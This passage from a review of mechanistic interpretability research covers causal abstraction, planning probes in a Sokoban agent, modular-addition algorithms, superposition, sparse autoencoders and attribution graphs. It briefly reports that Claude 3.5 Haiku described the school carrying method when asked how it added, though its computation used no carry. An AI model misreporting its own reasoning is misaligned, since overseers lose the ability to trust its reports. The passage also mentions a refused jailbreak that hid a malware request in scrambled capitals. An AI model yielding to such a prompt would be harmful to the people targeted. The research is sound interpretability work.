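Geiger and colleagues contrast the method with probing and attribution. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property, such as *x* + *y*, from a network's activations. It can succeed even if the network never uses that information. An attribution score does measure influence, but a single number for L can't show which quantities the network combines there.

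They applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain several quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, a transformer from Google, reached 88% accuracy on a hard test set, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step, following the grammar of the sentence. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly follows this structure but revealed no such structure in the LSTM. This difference plausibly explains the gap in accuracy, although the BERT network may also use other mechanisms.

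Mapping variables to sets of neurons works badly if each neuron takes part in representing several variables. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore looks for directions in activation space. It first rotates the activations with an alignment map φ, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

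new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(**h**_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(**h**_source))

Gradient descent adjusts the map φ so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then present this agreement as evidence, even though the search optimised for it, so the choice of which maps to allow became controversial.

### Looking for plans in a game-playing agent

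A more open-ended approach is to ask what any solution to the task would need, without committing to a full algorithm. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad move can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a convolutional network with three layers that run three times per move. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves. It still behaves as if it planned ahead. For instance, it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute.

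Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They designed one stage of the analysis for each requirement, though most of the evidence for evaluation comes from watching the plans form.

**Probing for concepts.** A plan in Sokoban has to represent where the agent will go and where the boxes will move. The researchers defined two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also have the value "never". They trained probes to read these concepts from the 32 activations at the corresponding position in the network. The probes did far better than ones that saw only the board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the concepts. Adding the activations of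 neighbouring squares helped little, so the information about each square is mostly at its own position.

Bush and colleagues decoded the whole board at successive moments. The decoded paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some examples, a direct route gave way to a longer, feasible one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the decoded plans came to predict its later actions better. This part of the evidence is the most open to interpretation, because a change in the decoded path does not prove that the network predicted the consequences of keeping the original one.

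**Intervening on plans.** A probe has a weight vector **w** for each direction and for "never". To change the plan at one square, the researchers added the relevant vector to the activations **g** there:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**

They built levels with a short route and a long one, marked squares on the short route as "never", and added the direction that leads onto the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They compared the results with those of random vectors of similar size, over 200 levels of each type:

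| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the agent, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Reroute the agent, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Reroute a box, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Reroute a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can drive the agent away from it. Their results also varied greatly between sets. The probe vectors still did much better, which shows that the agent's behaviour depends on these representations in the expected way.

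Probes locate information but not the computation that produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another agent with the same architecture and didn't need probes, because single channels already represent the plan. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, most of which are active at squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. When they removed what all the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute these channels from the current board, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect isn't mainly due to their greater number.

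Taufeeque and colleagues could then read the algorithm from the weights, much as the Distill researchers had done for curves. Some weights extend a path by one square in its own direction, and weaker ones allow it to turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked path and erase its last steps. As a test, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40 × 40 level.

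Sokoban suits this procedure unusually well because the board is a grid, the network's activations form a matching grid, and researchers can easily list what a plan must contain. Few language tasks have such obvious intermediate concepts.

### Addition by unfamiliar methods

Addition seems to be an equally convenient task, because everyone learns an algorithm for it at school. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that they had trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. Modulo 113, counting starts again at 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The network instead represents each number as an angle and adds the angles.

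For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113, so that the number *a* corresponds to the angle *wa*. The network represents the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb* and combines them by a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct answer. It adds these scores over a few values of *k*, which makes the correct answer stand out more. Removing the components for these values of *k* ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did not.

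Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the method above the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and found that some networks use another, which they called the "pizza". It averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 5 lies in the direction midway between 7 and 8, and doubling that angle gives 3 o'clock, which is 10 + 5. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 9 and 3, because the halfway point is the centre and has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles on which the numbers have different positions. Which method a network learned depended on details of its architecture and training, and some networks used both.

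*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., March 2025) uses learned features in place of neurons to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. Although the model learned from text that people wrote, the paper's account includes no step that corresponds to carrying the 1, which people do in written addition.

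But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method, including the carry. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. A model's own account is therefore a poor guide to which algorithm to test. Networks do sometimes reason as people do. In the same study, the model worked out which state a question was about before naming its capital.

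In these cases, Marr's computational level is nearly the same, but the algorithms differ. A task definition can specify what any solution must achieve, but a researcher who assumes the network uses the human algorithm may search for variables that the network doesn't have.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that interventions can settle which algorithm a network uses. They studied networks small enough to examine exhaustively and distinguished two approaches. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as in the search for attention heads. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as in causal abstraction.

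The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers listed every subgraph and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and tested whether each matched the network. Both matched on every swap, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

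Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary connection count as two circuits. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. And the circuit test requires only that a subgraph can compute XOR by itself, not that the intact network relies on it. The result for causal abstraction is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed the test meant to distinguish them.

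Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If φ can be any reversible function and not just a rotation, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The main conditions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that each layer can take on activations leading to every possible output. An unrestricted map can then do the computation that researchers attribute to the network. In effect, it identifies the base and the source from their activations, looks up what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supplies activations that make the network give that output.

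The researchers also showed this in practice, using the task of choosing the right name, for which Wang and colleagues had found a circuit in GPT-2 small. They tested an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but their most complex map gave near-perfect results from the start. Results with linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely.

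That seems to favour linear maps, but there is independent evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead too. It describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything, yet a swap can make gender appear to control the verb.

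Suppose the added neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and a separate direction that does control the verb is −1 for singular and positive for plural. For a sentence about a man, the two values are (−3, −1), and for one about a woman they are (3, −1). A rotation by 45 degrees creates a new coordinate that mixes the two. Swapping that coordinate from the second sentence into the first adds 3 to both values:

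(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The second value is now positive, so the model produces a plural verb. The difference came entirely from the useless neuron, and the rotation carried it to the direction that affects the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in real models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

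Their addition result is directly relevant to the case of Claude. The researchers note that a model can contain a direction that adds a constant to arithmetic results. A search for the carrying step taught in school could therefore seem to find it in a model that never carries. The search would link a direction that separates sums with and without a carry to a direction that adds 10.

### Replies, and a case for rules of inference

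Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If several explanations predict a network's behaviour and let people control it, each is useful, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. This is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but it doesn't help establish whether the model really carries the 1 when adding. Explanations that agree on tested inputs may also disagree on new ones.

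Another reply is to require that explanations hold beyond the data used to find them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that philosophers met the same difficulty decades ago. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, the claim that a physical system implements a computation becomes trivial. They defend causal abstraction and argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

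The 2025 experiments on non-linear maps give this reply some support. The maps failed when the test prompts contained names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had memorised the names. But the researchers note that their maps did work on new inputs in other experiments. Generalisation is therefore a useful test only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that would expose memorisation. Even then, passing the test shows only that a map captures something regular. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network a variable is represented.

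*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on statistics instead. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods detected apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper notes that many interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and comparing it with specific alternatives. A random network is an obvious control, and the perfect score on untrained Pythia models shows how useful that control can be.

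The most systematic reply is that of Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, published in November 2026. They argue that researchers have many methods for observing networks but no shared rules for what an observation entitles them to conclude. Drawing on the history of neuroscience, they propose five principles, plus a preliminary one that applies to all the others:

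| Principle | What it asks | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | How far does the result depend on the method? | Vary the metric and the type of intervention |
| 1. Object | Is the neuron, feature, circuit or larger population the right thing to study? | Test whether neighbouring levels explain the behaviour |
| 2. Use | Does the network use the information or merely contain it? | Change the information and observe later computations |
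| 3. Role | What does an important component do? | Predict which later quantities should change and which should not |
| 4. Organisation | How do the components depend on one another? | Disturb them separately and together |
| 5. Invariance | What stays the same in other conditions or networks? | Repeat the analysis, then reconsider the object of study |

An example from zebra finches shows why importance and role differ. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region stops a bird from singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing also disrupted other regions, so it did not isolate that region's role. As an example of organisation, Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity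 did not recover before the movement was due. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have shown.

Applying the principles would reveal several of the errors above. A successful probe on the added gender neuron would not satisfy the second principle, which requires evidence that the network uses the information. A swap appears to provide that evidence, but the third principle requires a prediction about what else should change. If gender controlled the verb, ablating the gender neuron should affect the verb, but it would not.

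Still, this is not a logic in the strict sense, because Hu and colleagues give no threshold for enough evidence and no procedure for choosing between explanations that pass the same tests, as in the XOR network. They also say that a single study may address only some of the principles. Their fifth principle is the most useful addition to a typical pipeline, because many circuit studies examine only one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, repeated their analysis on four more Sokoban agents and found similar path-extending weights. For modular addition, however, the same check shows that the clock algorithm explains some networks and the pizza algorithm explains others.

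## Learned features in place of neurons, 2022–2025

Every stage of a pipeline depends on the choice of units, and a circuit built from polysemantic neurons may be impossible to interpret even if researchers trace it accurately. From 2022 on, many researchers therefore stopped using neurons as the basic units and trained a second network to find better ones. These learned units, called features, are easier to label than neurons and can give much smaller circuits. But they only approximate what the model computes, so researchers have to check the resulting circuits against the original model.

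### Why a network might mix its concepts

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space. A space with *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network represents more than *m* concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and those concepts interfere with one another.

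Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when this is worthwhile. Its input **x** lists the strengths of *n* features, most of which are zero at any one time. The network has to squeeze them into fewer than *n* numbers and then recover them:

**h** = W**x**

**x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

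In the simplest case, two equally important features have to share a single number. The network can store only one of them, or it can store both with opposite signs, so that *h* = x₁ − x₂. If *h* is 0.8, the ReLU gives 0.8 for the first feature and 0 for the second. If *h* is −0.8, it gives 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Sharing fails only when both features are active. If both have a strength of 0.8, for example, *h* is 0 and the network loses both.

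Suppose that each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and that its strength is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average losses are:

| Arrangement | Average loss | If *p* = 0.05 | If *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store one feature and guess the other's average | *p*/3 − *p*²/4 | 0.0160 | 0.083 |
| Store both with opposite signs | *p*²/3 | 0.0008 | 0.333 |

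Sharing is better whenever *p* is below 4/7. For features active 5% of the time, sharing reduces the loss by a factor of about 19. Many concepts in language are plausibly this rare, since most topics are absent from most sentences.

In larger versions of the model, Elhage and colleagues found that features in superposition form regular geometric arrangements, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions. They also trained a network to compute absolute values while its features were in superposition, so superposition can affect computation as well as storage. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports similar experiments with 1,000 features. Most features had vectors with length close to 1 or 0, so the network represented some well and dropped others. It tended to keep the more frequent ones.

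These experiments show that superposition can arise, and under what conditions, but they don't show which features a language model has, because the researchers chose the toy model's features themselves.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's concepts are directions that are seldom active, a second network might be able to recover them from activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this by rewriting an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

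**f** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec**f** + **b**_dec

Each entry of **f** is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

loss = ‖**x̂** − **x**‖ + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the size of the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the activations. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

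Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using about 2 billion tokens. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. On average, between 3 and 215 features were active on a token, depending on the part of the model. The SAEs explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations.

The penalty also influences which features an SAE finds. Suppose a model stores two concepts in perpendicular directions, both with strength 1. With a separate feature for each, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If the two concepts often occur together, training may produce a combined feature even though the model uses the concepts separately. An SAE feature is evidence about the model's own units, but it also depends on how the researcher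 defined sparsity.

### Circuits made of sparse features

Marks and colleagues combined SAEs with attribution scores in one of the most complete pipelines of the period. They applied it to Pythia-70M and to Google's Gemma-2 2B:

1. Obtain an SAE for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer.
2. Rewrite each activation as **x** = Σ fᵢ**v**ᵢ + **b** + **ε**, where **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and **ε** is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Treat every feature and every error **ε** as a node.
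3. Estimate each node's effect on the behaviour *m*. For a feature, attribution patching gives (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) × (∂m/∂**x** · **v**ᵢ).
4. Keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold. Score the connections between them and apply a second threshold.
5. Label the remaining features from the text that activates them and the tokens whose probabilities change when they are ablated.
6. If the circuit contains something unwanted, remove those features from the model.

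Because step 2 keeps the errors, the sum still equals **x** exactly and the model's output doesn't change. Without them, the graph would describe a somewhat different model. But each error is a whole vector with no label and may contain many concepts. In step 3, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten points because attribution patching underestimated the effects of some nodes in the earliest layers.

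The method was tested on four types of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the next verb should be "does" rather than "do". Feature circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half. Ablating a few features also destroyed the behaviour, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

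These ratios overstate the advantage of features. An error node contains far more information than a neuron, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, and performance fell sharply when they removed the error nodes of the residual stream. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early components respond to specific words and the test sentences used different ones. Their "neurons" include some outside the MLP layers, so the comparison doesn't show how small a circuit of MLP neurons alone could be.

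The evidence that features are easier to understand is more direct. Raters scored the interpretability of units in Pythia from 0 to 100:

| Units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Highest-scoring for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Highest-scoring for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might give different scores.

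The researchers had to raise the threshold until each circuit had few enough nodes for people to read. For sentences with a relative clause, such as the one about the athlete, this left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others promote matching verbs. A second pathway detects where the clause ends and brings information about the subject to that point. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural. This algorithm is plausible, but both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

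### Editing a model by removing features

Using the labels to change how a model behaves on new data is a stronger test of them. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Since gender predicted the right answer perfectly, the classifiers relied on it heavily. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant to the profession, including one that was active on words related to women and promoted "husband" and "née". In Gemma, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant.

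They ablated these features and then retrained the last step of the classifier on the same biased data. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched each person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender, on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that ignores gender should match gender about half the time.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma |
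|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Neurons removed instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

After retraining, the edited classifiers did as well as ones trained on balanced data, which the researchers had not used for the edit. Removing the same number of random SAE features had almost no effect. Removing neurons worked badly even when the researchers chose them using the balanced data, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also mattered for profession.

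This is good evidence that the labels are accurate enough to be useful, but not that the task needs SAEs. A simpler method, which describes each biography by its similarity to 20 job-related keywords such as "surgery" and "tenure", reached 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma. On Gemma, that is better than removing features without retraining.

Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of behaviours to study. They grouped passages of text by what happens inside Pythia when it predicts the next token, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In the circuit for one group, where the next word is "to", the researchers found two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "asked to", and one for phrases with an object in between, as in "asked us to". They say that evaluating these circuits is an open problem.

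The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is the number of SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the method needs three per layer, which together usually have more parameters than the model itself.

### Transcoders

SAE features are also hard to trace through MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The strength of one feature's effect on another across an MLP layer therefore varies with what else is active.

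A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer's computation instead of rewriting its activations. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output, again using a few active features. A feature in an earlier transcoder then acts on one in a later transcoder through the residual stream, and the strength of this link is the dot product of two weight vectors:

weight from *s* to *t* = (output weights of *s*) · (input weights of *t*)

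Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into a method that Anthropic could apply to one of its commercial models. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With **x** as the residual stream, **y** as the true MLP output and ℓ as the layer:

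**a**_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ **x**_ℓ)

**ŷ**_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ **a**_k

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖**ŷ**_ℓ − **y**_ℓ‖² + λ × Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖**d**ᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, **d**ᵢ contains all the output weights of feature *i*, and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore roughly a count of active features, and it is still lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones.

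Cross-layer features shorten the graphs. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders represent this as a chain of nearly identical features. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. When they used cross-layer transcoders, features in the first layer replaced this path. For another prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps in the graph built with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 in the one built with cross-layer transcoders.

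The shorter cross-layer graph may also be less accurate. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. If the same happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, a replacement built from a transcoder with 10 million features agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the prompts. The test was harder than average because it used prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, half is too low for researchers to study the replacement as if it were the original model.

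### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues dealt with the remaining gap one prompt at a time. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation.
2. Build a local replacement model. It uses the transcoder's features but keeps the recorded attention weights and divisors fixed. At every layer and token position, add an error node equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction.
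3. Make a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely next token.
4. Calculate the edges. The edge from *s* to *t* is the activation of *s* times the total weight of all routes to *t* that pass through no other feature.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features, and group those with similar roles into supernodes.
7. Change the supernodes' activations in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

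After step 2, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Fixing the attention weights and divisors also makes the interactions in step 4 linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the token "Austin", receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, from a "capital" feature with activation 1 and weight 1, and from an error node that contributes −0.5. Its total input is 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5. If its threshold is below 3.5, its activation is also 3.5. Unlike an attribution patching score, this sum is exact, but only for the replacement model.

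For step 5, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along routes of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from "say Austin" and 40% directly from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Because the calculation uses absolute values, suppression counts as much as support, so a feature can rank highly even if its positive and negative effects cancel.

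By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers built an interactive viewer for following paths through it.

Researchers reduce the graph further by grouping features. In one case study, the model completes the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but here only its first letter matters, so the researchers treat them as one supernode. They tried to automate this step but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in their papers therefore depend on human judgement about which differences matter.

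Step 7 requires care because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers. The researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold them fixed there, and let the later layers respond. The direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how they calculate the edges, so they learn little from testing it and more from testing whether the predicted effects continue through further features to the output. Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that zeroing has too little effect because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

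### Intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first work out that the state is Texas, as a person would, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

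In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. Both pathways lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers chose the supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that weren't capitals. These results are consistent with two separate pathways that meet near the output.

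For the main test, they built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. In swaps where the replacement was not a US state, they had to activate the new features more strongly.

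Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B using *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building such graphs. They also found a group of "Texas" features, which they multiplied by −4 while setting the "California" features to ten times their original activation in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Sacramento" rose to 30%, and that of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%.

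The swap shows that the representation of the state can determine which capital the model names, as two-step reasoning requires. It doesn't measure how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer. The interventions also pushed activations well outside their normal range. Features for California might make "Sacramento" more likely at ten times their usual strength even if they contribute little at normal strength.

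When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes considers possible rhymes before starting the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line. In one example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Interventions at other positions had no such effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They discovered the plan from the graph, without having to propose it as a variable in advance as causal abstraction would have required.

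### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough and subjective, and the examples they published are the successes. They say that even these examples describe only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best one on the 18-layer model. Errors enter a graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malicious software that used scrambled capital letters in an attempt to get past its safeguards. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so they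 could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also don't explain attention, because the method fixes the attention weights. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word, but not that an induction head attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Researchers had explained this mechanism in much smaller models years earlier. Similarly, when Claude chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B without explaining how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

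The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when they matter to the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why these features are off. The researchers found the features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

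Each graph also holds for only one prompt. The fixed weights between transcoder features could in principle provide a map for all prompts, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so never matter. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

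This produced more interpretable connections, but it can make a tiny weight look important if the two features often occur together. It also misses inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active at the same time, so the adjusted weight is zero.

The features may be too specific to carry over between prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. Labels were also unreliable. In their study of addition, the researchers could check every feature against all pairs of two-digit numbers, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone.

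Finally, the replacement model may produce the same activations as the original model through different computations. To test this, the researchers disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and the similarity declined with each further layer. In another test, on 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by ablation. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about nearby features, but they are much less reliable about effects many layers away.

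### Open tools and work on attention

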